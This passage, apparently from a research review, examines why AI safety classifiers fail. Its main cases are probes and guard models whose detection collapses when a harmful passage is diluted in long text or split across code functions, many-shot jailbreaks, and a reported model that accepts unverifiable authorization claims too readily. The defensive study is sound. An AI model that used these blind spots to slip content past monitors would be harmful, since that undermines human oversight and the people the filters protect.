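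The researchers set each probe's threshold using a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and only 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. They used a validation set of short requests, so the thresholds did not account for long texts.

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which delays dilution but does not prevent it. If harmful tokens get m times the weight of other tokens, the probe in the earlier example misses the passage once the text is longer than 20 + 100m tokens. With m at 100, the limit is about 10,000 tokens, which is longer than any of the short attacks. A text of 900,000 tokens needs an m of about 9,000, and training on short texts does little to raise m that far.

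The rolling-window attention probe never averages over the whole text:

1. A small neural network turns each token's activations into a score and a weight.
2. At each position, the probe takes the weighted average of the scores of the latest ten tokens.
3. The highest of these averages becomes the score of the whole text.

The probe runs ten heads in parallel, each a separately learned set of scores and weights. In the example, at least one ten-token window lies entirely inside the harmful passage and averages 5. The text therefore scores 5 whether it has 120 tokens or a million.

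The researchers also tried probes that skip the window and use only each head's highest-scoring token. The table gives the results on long texts.

| Probe | Long texts in training | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-window attention | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
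| Highest running score | No | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single tokens | No | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest single tokens, trained as an attention probe | No | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | No | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Changing the combining rule while keeping the same short training texts removed nearly all of the attention probe's misses. The averaging probe and the attention probe trained on short texts raised almost no false alarms on long texts, but only because they flagged almost nothing, since dilution pulls the score of every long text towards that of harmless text.

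A probe's design also mattered more than its random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. The median run of the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, against 6.4% for the averaging probe. Choosing the run that did best on the validation set instead of the median run typically lowered the error by only 0.3 points. The ranking among the best designs is much less certain, because the error bars are wide.

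A single summary score can hide a failure on long texts. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the weight on missed attacks cut from 5 to 1, the attention probe trained on short texts missed 92.21% of long attacks. Its overall weighted error was still only 0.94%, close to the rolling-window probe's 0.88%.

The rolling window also still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work well on unfamiliar inputs.

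### Long training data also cured the attention probe

The attention probe's failure was data-limited, which complicates the view that design sets the limit. Training on long texts fixed its failure to find a short harmful passage in a very long text, so its design had enough capacity for the task, but it had not learned the task from short examples. But the rolling-window probe, trained on the same short examples, hardly had this failure.

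The averaging probe's failure appears to come from its design. Kramár and colleagues did not train it on long texts, but the formula for n* implies that doing so would help little. So whether a missed passage in a long text is a data problem or a design problem depends on which probe missed it.

The choice of probe also depends on budget. The attention probe may suit a team that can pay 22 times the training cost once, but a team that retrains its probes often or wants to compare thousands of designs has a strong reason to prefer a probe that learns from short texts.

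The researchers gave AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, the code for an attention probe. It produced about 2,500 designs. The researchers kept two, both of which take highest scores instead of averages. After training only on short texts, the later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long texts. But the score that guided the search included errors on long texts, so the team still needed long examples to find a design that could be trained without them. Testing a probe on long texts is much easier than training on them, though, because many ordinary processors can share the work.

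A design that suits long texts is not always the best one for other texts. On public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983, against 0.979 for the rolling-window probe. The difference is small, but it suggests that the rolling window makes the probe slightly less flexible, which is a disadvantage on short texts similar to the training texts.

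### More windows, more false alarms

Taking the highest score solves dilution but causes more false alarms on long texts, because every window in a harmless text is another chance to cross the threshold by accident. If that chance is one in a million for each window, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it still rises with length.

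The lower half of the table fits this pattern. The probe with the highest running score missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but flagged 13.55% of harmless long texts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. Two of the probes that used single tokens missed no long attacks, but flagged 43.97% and 82.14% of harmless long texts, which makes the second useless on its own.

Some of these false alarms come from the threshold. With the lower weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds, the probe flagged only 3.82% of harmless long texts, down from 43.97%, and missed only 2.16% of long attacks. But it missed 24.13% of short attacks, up from 8.35%. The highest score in a text tends to rise with length, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both short and long texts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the problem, since one odd token can no longer set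 the score by itself.

High-scoring words can also cause false alarms in texts of ordinary length. A biologist's harmless conversation may be full of terms that also appear in requests about weapons. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that more harmless examples will not fully fix this. Anthropic's probe still raised false alarms after training on many harmless texts about the sensitive subjects. They blame the training rule, which gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring windows and so teaches the probe to react to keywords.

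They replaced this rule with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long. They also added a penalty during training when the high scores within a harmless conversation varied widely. They changed only the rule and kept the data fixed, using conversations about chemical weapons and harmless chemistry. A version of AUC that gives more weight to low false positive rates rose from 78.9 to 81.7 out of 100 for a probe on Llama 3.1, from 73.5 to 76.2 on Qwen3 and from 76.4 to 78.1 on Gemma 2.

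Because the data stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the combining rule matters. The gain is modest, though, and for Llama it is about as large as the variation between training runs. It may be modest partly because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single very high-scoring word raises the scores of up to 16 windows, so it can fill all eight places in the average by itself.

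He and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe still does worse on long expert conversations full of technical terms, where harmless discussion scores high throughout. No rule for combining scores can help much if the scores themselves are wrong. The fault may lie in the features, or in how the probe learned to use them.

### Guard models on long texts

Language models that read the text directly can also miss a harmful passage. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 55.41% of the long attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06%.

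In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how guard models behave as texts get longer. They started with neutral text from Wikipedia and removed every piece that any of a set of guard models flagged. They then placed labelled examples from 17 public safety benchmarks in the remaining text, each at one of five positions, to make texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. They ran 15 guard models on these texts, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately.

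On average, the guards caught 76.0% of the harmful examples in texts of 250 words and 25.1% in texts of 32,000 words. The share of harmless examples that they correctly passed hardly changed, falling by 1.3 points. The averages hide large differences:

| Guard model | Harmful examples caught, 250 words | Harmful examples caught, 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 14.5% |
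| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |

Some guards also stopped giving readable verdicts. At 32,000 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs did not follow its own format, and the researchers counted these as errors. Replacing the Wikipedia text with chat conversations, code or Chinese text still produced drops of 33 to 41 points across six guards, so the effect does not depend on Wikipedia.

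A longer text has more words, and the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of them. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts that contained only the harmful example, repeated to the required length. On these texts, detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, about 18 points, compared with 51 points in the main test. So most of the loss in the main test came from dilution, though length alone also lowered detection. The control is slightly artificial, since a text that repeats the same harmful request hundreds of times is an odd input for any classifier.

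Guard models do not average token scores, so dilution must work differently in them. They are language models, which use attention weights to set how much each token draws on every other token. In six guard models, the researchers measured how much attention the last token before the verdict gave to the harmful passage. As the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. Neither fell this way in the texts that repeated the harmful example.

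The texts grew 128-fold, so a plain average would have cut the passage's share about 128-fold. The guards lost much less of the passage's signal than an averaging probe would have, but they still lost too much. Position also affected detection, whereas a plain average weights every position equally. In texts of 16,000 words, the guards' detection rate was about 31 percentage points higher for harmful requests at the beginning or end than for those in the middle.

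Two interventions support the attention explanation. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage from the guards, detection on long texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only the same number of words of random filler visible, it fell to 24.0%. They also multiplied the attention paid to the harmful passage by up to eight in 5% of the models' attention heads, the components that compute these weights. They chose heads that already favoured harmful passages at every length. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The gain is small, so weak attention in those heads can explain only part of the loss.

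### Checking the text in pieces

If dilution is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to give the guard shorter texts. Chen and colleagues tried this without retraining the guard. They split each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each chunk and flagged the whole text if any chunk was flagged. They chose the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it was a request or an answer, and kept any flag the guard had raised on the whole text.

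Chunking raised the six guards' average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0 on texts that the researchers had not used to choose chunk sizes. On 32,000-word texts, the average roughly doubled, from 40.2 to 79.4. The guards also caught all 320 many-shot jailbreaks, which are long prompts that open with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Without chunking, they caught 73.6%. These prompts are an easy test for the method because the examples are themselves harmful, so almost every chunk contains something to flag.

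The gains went mostly to guards that had been weak on long texts. PolyGuard, one of the most robust, gained nothing on average over five test sets, and the strict version of Qwen3Guard gained 1.75 points. At 32,000 words, the guards processed 2.9 times as many tokens as they would have in a single pass.

The larger drawback is more false alarms, for the same reason as with windows. With 64-word chunks, the six guards flagged an average of 21.8% of harmless texts of 250 words and 75.5% of harmless texts of 32,000 words, which contain 512 chunks. With 512-word chunks, the figures were 14.2% and 34.9%. Even with the chosen chunk sizes, the false positive rate over all lengths rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The Wikipedia text had already passed a screen by guard models, so ordinary documents would probably set off more false alarms.

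Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening the attention of the selected heads so that each concentrates on fewer tokens. This raised the average score over the five test sets by 12.6 points, compared with 21.8 for chunking, but it increased false alarms much less than chunking did, from 16.9% to 21.9%. The method requires access to the guard model's internals, so a team that rents its guard through an online service cannot use it.

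*AprielGuard* (2025) gives a second example of how chunking can raise false alarms. ServiceNow, a software company, tested several guards on simulated records of AI agents at work, some up to 32,000 tokens long. One guard, Meta's very small Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, reads only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each record into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score. The guard caught 75% of the attacks but also flagged 71% of the harmless records. Its false positive rate was 17% on benchmarks made up mostly of short prompts.

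That rise may have causes other than chunking. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, an IBM guard that read the records whole, flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Agent records contain tool calls and system messages that are rare in many guards' training data, which may be enough to cause errors.

### Design or data in guard models

LongGuard shows that guards fail on long texts and that a change of procedure helps. It leaves open whether retraining could also have helped, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left it out. Most guards learn from short texts, so the failure could come from a lack of long training texts, as it did for Google's attention probe.

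Some of their own measurements suggest that training on longer examples might make the guards better at finding harm in long texts. They compared each of the six guards with the general language model that its developers had started from. The attention heads that pay most attention to harmful passages were largely the same in both, but in texts of 32,000 words they paid 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention to the passage in the guards. Training on mostly short safety examples had therefore already strengthened the ability to find harm in long texts.

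ServiceNow did train its guard, AprielGuard, on long texts, with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. AprielGuard caught 91% of the attacks in the agent records and flagged 1% of the records without an attack. LlamaGuard3-8B caught 18% of the attacks and the strict version of Qwen3Guard caught 13%. The comparison favours AprielGuard for reasons other than length, because ServiceNow built the test and AprielGuard's training data included agent records and attacks on agents, which the other guards' training data mostly lacked. The result shows that a guard can do well on long records without chunking, but not how much of its success came from training on long examples.

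A small experiment comes closer to separating the two causes. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied kNNGuard, a classifier that needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples and compares the activations at the last token of a new text with those of the most similar examples. On harmful content, its AUC was 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding a second set of longer examples for longer texts raised the AUC on the texts of more than 1,000 tokens to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it again, to 0.828.

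New examples therefore recovered 0.168 and the new combining rule another 0.106. The split might have been different if Ronchetti had changed the rule first. The study is also small, with two language models and at most 300 test texts in each length group. Its long texts are not typical cases of dilution, because the harmful material ran all the way through them, so the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. The original kNNGuard did worse on long texts partly because activations at the end of a long text differ from those at the end of a short one, whatever the content. Longer examples correct for this difference directly.

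Splitting a text also creates a limit at any chunk size. Ronchetti tested whether kNNGuard could tell when an answer contradicted the document it was supposed to rely on, which requires comparing two parts of the text. A version that compared the meaning of separate 256-token chunks performed close to chance at every length. The same difficulty applies to the attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers that scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a program. A guard that reads 256 words at a time may classify each function as harmless, and combining the verdicts cannot recover a question that no single chunk contains.

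## The view that the internal representation sets the limit

A better rule for combining scores cannot help when the scores are based on features that do not distinguish a harmful text from a harmless one. Every safety classifier works from numbers that an earlier stage computes. That stage may be a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers; or the network whose activations a probe reads. Developers usually freeze this stage while they train the classifier. People who think the representation sets the limit argue that many persistent mistakes originate in the frozen features.

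### Colliding features and tangled features

A classifier computes features φ(x) of a text x and applies a rule g to them, so its verdict is g(φ(x)). If two texts have the same features, they get the same verdict, whatever g is and however many examples it was trained on. Any mistakes this forces are irreducible error for a classifier that uses only those features.

Consider three sentences, with "vermin" standing in for a slur:

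1. "They are vermin." (harmful)
2. "Calling them vermin is vile." (harmless, because it quotes the slur to condemn it)
3. "They are human." (harmless)

If the only feature is whether "vermin" appears, the first two sentences have the same value, so no rule can classify both correctly. Adding a second feature, whether "vile" appears, separates them. The three sentences become (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and subtracting the second feature from the first gives 1 for the harmful sentence and 0 for the other two.

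A fourth sentence, "Calling them human is vile", is harmful without any slur. Its features are (0, 1), so all four sentences have different features, but no weighted sum can label them all correctly. A rule with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b flags any text with a positive score. Flagging the two harmful sentences requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be positive. Passing the two harmless ones requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so the same quantity must be zero or negative. If the four sentences are equally common, the lowest error rate a weighted sum can reach is 25%.

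These features are tangled, meaning that the sentences have different feature values but no flat boundary separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones. A slightly more complex rule does separate them. With x₁ and x₂ for the two features, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 for both harmful sentences and 0 for both harmless ones. Polynomial probes, which *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) covers, multiply activations together in this way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a probe that gets a curved boundary by passing the activations through a small extra layer, and a set of 16 probes that flags a token if any one of them does. Such rules can separate tangled features, but they cannot fix a collision, where a harmful and a harmless sentence have the same activations.

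### Quoted slurs and broken code

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often systems confuse quoting harmful language with using it. They paired hateful or misleading statements with replies that rebut them, often by repeating their words. An older fake-news classifier flagged 97.9% of the replies to misinformation, about what one would expect if it reacted only to the subject. GPT-4 flagged 10.2% of them.

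The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. It mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation for uses. When it made this mistake, it flagged the reply as harmful 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% otherwise. Prompts that explained the difference between use and mention significantly reduced the errors. A prompt adds no training examples and changes no weights, so GPT-4 could already tell use from mention in many of these texts but had not been applying the distinction.

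Embedding models can give nearly identical embeddings to two texts that need different labels. The *ExecRetrieval* (2026) benchmark tests whether a model can find the function that matches a query among 4,694 pieces of code. The collection also holds four copies of each correct function, each with a single change that breaks it. When four leading embedding models ranked the wrong code first, they had picked a broken copy of the right function between 91.5% and 99.4% of the time. The embeddings evidently captured what a function is about much better than whether it works.

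This is a near-collision, since the vectors of the working and broken code differ slightly. A classifier trained on that exact difference might detect it. But the classifier would have to give the difference heavy weight, and unrelated changes in the text could easily outweigh it.

### How many combinations fit in a fixed number of dimensions

An embedding has a fixed number of dimensions, often about a thousand. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many distinctions a vector of fixed size can support in search. An embedding model turns every document and query into a unit vector, scores each document by how closely its vector points in the query's direction, and returns the k highest-scoring documents.

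With two dimensions, every document and every query is a point on a circle. The two documents nearest to a query are always next to each other on the circle, so with 46 documents, queries can return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs. No query can return any of the other 989, and training cannot raise the number above 46. More dimensions allow queries to return more sets of documents, but the number is still limited for any fixed number of dimensions.

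Weller and colleagues put a number on this for the case where the right documents must beat the wrong ones by a clear margin, 2γ. Each set of k documents needs a query vector of its own, and the vectors for two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n, then:

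C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair from a million documents. They need at least 425 to return every possible set of 100, and at least 3,296 for every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Real models need more than this minimum. To find out how much more, the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, until each query returned its own two documents. They added documents until the method failed. The method needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, while the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions could return every pair from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions every pair from about 250 million.

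They then built a search test called LIMIT out of 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?". Each question has exactly two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the profiles. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their first 100 results. Training one model on similar questions raised the share of right profiles that appeared in its first ten results from nearly zero to 2.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the 46 profiles and all the questions together, answered every question correctly.

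### Dimensions do not explain the poor search results

Later work supports the mathematics but not its use to explain the results on LIMIT. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions, or five for LIMIT, are enough if the right documents only have to score higher than the others, by however small a margin. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46 profiles into 12 dimensions when they adjusted the vectors directly, and the models they tested had at least 1,024.

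Training also helped far more in this second study, raising the share of correct profiles in the first ten results from about 1% to about 40%. But the model then did much worse on ordinary web search. For models that keep one vector per token instead of one per text, the share rose from 40% to 98%, with almost no loss of earlier performance.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that even the largest possible margin needs only k × log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, so going from a million documents to a billion adds few dimensions. They also found that the training objective in Weller and colleagues' direct test needs many more dimensions than an alternative, which may explain some of the gap between 18 dimensions and 4.

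The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which froze the document vectors of 20 search datasets and computed the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors found more than 95% of the right documents, even with a small, old embedding model. Models trained to turn questions into vectors rarely found more than 50%. On one group of datasets, a large model trained on the task found 98.2% of the right documents for questions it had trained on and 24.5% for new ones. The document vectors allowed almost perfect search, but the model had not learned to use them for new questions. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of training might do better.

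Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network can perform perfectly, but that no method using only averages over the training data can practically learn. Under certain conditions, ordinary neural network training is such a method. An algorithm that uses individual examples solves the task quickly. So a failure can look like a limit of the features when the training method is at fault.

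In some constructed cases, though, the features are the limit. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of search problems for which the size of a single vector must grow exponentially, while several smaller vectors per text stay manageable. On the paper's benchmark, training barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

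### What the limit means for a safety classifier

The limit set by the number of dimensions applies only partly to safety classifiers. It restricts how many different questions can be answered from one set of frozen features, and a search engine has to handle a new question with every search. Most safety classifiers only judge whether each text is harmful, and a single direction in the feature space can be enough for that.

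The limit matters more for a classifier that assigns many labels at once. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, studied classifiers that compute one weighted sum of the features per label. With n labels and d features, such a classifier can produce at most this many combinations of labels:

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

With three labels and two features, the classifier can output 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 label combinations, and no input can produce the other two. In practice, a classifier that assigned 8,921 medical codes from 50 features could not output a combination of seven codes that one report in the test set needed.

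Safety classifiers usually have a few dozen categories at most and hundreds or thousands of features, so every combination of categories is possible. Even with fewer features than categories, Grivas and colleagues show how to guarantee every combination of up to k labels with 2k + 1 features. If no text belongs to more than three categories of harm, seven features are enough. The limit could affect a service that stores one vector per message and compares it with whatever policy each customer writes, because each policy would be a new query.

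The same formula counts the ways one weighted sum can label n texts. With two features and a constant, d is 3, and a weighted sum can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four sentences. It cannot produce the labeling in the "vermin" example or its reverse. With thousands of features, a weighted sum can fit any labeling of thousands of texts. A probe therefore rarely fails to fit its training data because it has too few dimensions, and a good fit on a small training set is little evidence that the features separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

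### When the features move

A classifier can also fail because its features change after training. If a company updates the model that supplies the features but not the classifier, the classifier applies its old weights to numbers that now mean something slightly different. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* and measured the drop in performance by ROC-AUC.

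The AUC that the probe studies report is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged as the threshold moves. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve, so it does not depend on any one threshold.

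The researchers took 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and trained a weighted-sum classifier on embeddings from two Qwen models. They then froze the classifier and altered the test embeddings by adding random noise to every number, moving all embeddings in the same direction, or rotating them. ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.51. Noise of size 0.01 lowered ROC-AUC by less than 5%, but noise of size 0.028 reduced the classifier to chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with more than 80% confidence, so a team that watched only the confidence scores might not notice the failure.

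The paper understates the size of its shifts. It equates noise of size 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but the noise applies separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. Its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and because the embedding has length 1, the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves by the same amount. This is hard to explain, because such a shift changes all the scores almost equally and so should hardly affect their ranking.

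No real model update was involved, and the researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. One later comparison suggests that real updates are less disruptive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of models. A probe trained on the base model ranked requests about as well on two of its successors as on the base model, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

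Retraining the classifier corrects drift. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining at every model update and checking the result on a labelled test set, though they did not measure how much retraining recovers. A team needs few new labels, because it can run its old labelled texts through the new model. Retraining should fully repair a rotation, which rearranges the features without losing any information. Drift is therefore closer to a data-limited failure than to a limit of the representation.

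### Whether the activations already separate harm

The representation view would be strongest if language models' activations lacked the information a safety classifier needs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that they contain it in a form that a simple classifier can use. Probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. But these probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a weighted sum of that layer's activations needs about 4,000. The result shows that the information is present, but gives little indication of whether a much simpler classifier could use it.

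*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes mostly learn surface patterns. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well as probes, and the probes failed badly once researchers removed the telltale wording from the data. The underlying models could judge the same requests well when asked directly, so the information was available somewhere in their processing. The probes had instead learned a shortcut that worked on their training data, as guard models did with the refusal data.

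### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Low-resource languages are a good test of the view because language models see little text in them, so the models' features for them might well be too weak to separate harmful from harmless requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. They studied the models' own refusals, not a separate guard model.

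The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese. They refused 78.9% in seven middle-tier languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They also refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so general confusion cannot explain the drop.

The researchers then looked for harm in the activations:

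1. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, and did the same for harmless ones.
2. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gives a direction in activation space.
3. They scored each new request by how far its activations lie along that direction.

These scores separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages too, mostly with an AUC above 0.85. Removing the direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages.

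The problem was that the scores shifted downward. Suppose harmful English requests score about 6, harmless ones about 0, and the threshold is 3. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 2 and harmless ones about −2, the harmful ones still mostly rank higher, but the old threshold misses most of them. A threshold of 0 would catch them. One or two labelled examples of each kind per language were often enough to find a better threshold. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues' Swahili repair, which took 20 conversations, seems similar.

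Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from ten such directions and added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flagged a request, they added the harm direction to the model's activations, and otherwise they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

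| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Low-resource, after the repair | Harmful low-resource requests the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 32.2% |

Separation was weakest in Llama. Its classifier missed nearly a third of the harmful requests even after seeing examples in the same language. Without those examples, the repair made Llama's behavior worse. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests from Indonesia, the best version for Llama averaged 71% accuracy over harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 90% for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, the representation view may well be right, and better features may be the only full remedy.

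Yoruba was weak in a different way, because Qwen's refusals hardly depended on whether a request was harmful. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. After the repair, it refused 87.2% of the harmful requests but also 48.6% of the harmless ones.

In Amharic, Qwen had the features but usually did not refuse harmful requests. The classifier flagged 83.6% of these requests, but Qwen refused only 4.4% before the repair and 32.2% after it. In more than half of all cases, Qwen answered a flagged request even after the researchers added the direction. A separate classifier that blocked flagged requests would not have depended on Qwen refusing them.

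The high AUC values may overstate how well the features capture harm. The harmful requests came from collections of attacks, the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, and Google Translate produced the versions in most of the other languages, so a direction could partly reflect the difference between the sources, which Fomin's probes had learned to recognize. The effect on refusals makes it unlikely that the direction reflects only this difference. On the Indonesian benchmark, whose requests native speakers wrote or edited, most of the remaining errors involved leaks of private information, misleading claims and excessive reliance on chatbots. Such requests contain fewer openly dangerous words than requests about weapons.

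## The view that the needed information is not in the text

A harmful request and a harmless one sometimes consist of exactly the same words. If a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack use the same words to ask how to grow a particular virus, any given model computes the same activations for both requests. More training data, different scoring rules and better features cannot separate the two, because the difference lies in who is asking and why. People who hold this view think that many of the errors that remain after retraining and redesign are of this kind. A team can then either give the system more information or accept the errors and choose whether to block more harmless requests or allow more harmful ones.

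### One text from a thousand people

If 1,000 people send a chatbot the same text and 10 of them mean harm, a classifier that reads only the text gives all 1,000 messages the same score. It either flags them all, which blocks 990 legitimate users, or passes them all, which helps 10 people do harm.

Flagging at random does not solve this problem. If the system flags each message with probability q, it catches 10q harmful senders and blocks 990q legitimate ones on average, so at q = 0.3 it catches about 3 attackers and blocks about 297 legitimate users. On average, it flags the same share of harmful and legitimate messages, so its AUC on this text is 0.5, no better than chance.

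More labels only make the estimate of η, the probability of harm given the text, more precise. Here η is 1%. With 1,000 labelled copies of the message, a team could estimate η to within about 0.3 percentage points, and with 100,000 copies to within about 0.03. The extra precision rarely changes what the team should do. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the team should block everyone who sends the message when c is above 99 and no one when it is below.

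Real requests are less uniform. Suppose 5 of the 10 attackers use a telltale phrase that only 10 of the 990 legitimate senders use. Training data would help a classifier learn the phrase, and it would then catch those 5 attackers while raising 10 false alarms. The other 985 messages would be as hard to classify as before. Attackers can also drop the phrase once they notice that it gets them blocked, and the classifier then loses what it gained. The irreducible error of a classifier that reads only text therefore depends partly on the attackers' skill, and it can rise over time.

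### What a check on the sender adds

Now suppose the company also checks who is asking. The check clears 900 of the 990 legitimate senders and mistakenly clears 1 of the 10 others. If the system answers only the people it has cleared, it makes 90 false alarms and 1 miss.

| Rule | Legitimate users blocked | Harmful users answered | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 | 10c |
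| Block everyone | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Answer only those the check has cleared | 90 | 1 | 90 + c |

Let c be how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. If c is 100, the three rules are as bad as 1,000, 990 and 190 false alarms. The check is the best rule when c is between 10 and 900. Below 10, the company does better to answer everyone, and above 900 it does better to refuse everyone.

A team that counted all mistakes equally would reject the check, since it produces 91 errors while answering everyone produces 10. The check looks better only if the team decides that a miss is much worse than other mistakes.

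The check must also rely on something an attacker cannot easily fake. If the system cleared anyone who claimed to work at a hospital, all 10 attackers would claim that too. Assuming 900 legitimate senders made the same claim, the rule would produce 90 false alarms and 10 misses, which is worse than having no rule.

Models themselves can accept such statements too readily. Anthropic found in a behavioral audit that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

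### Claude Fable 5 and biology questions

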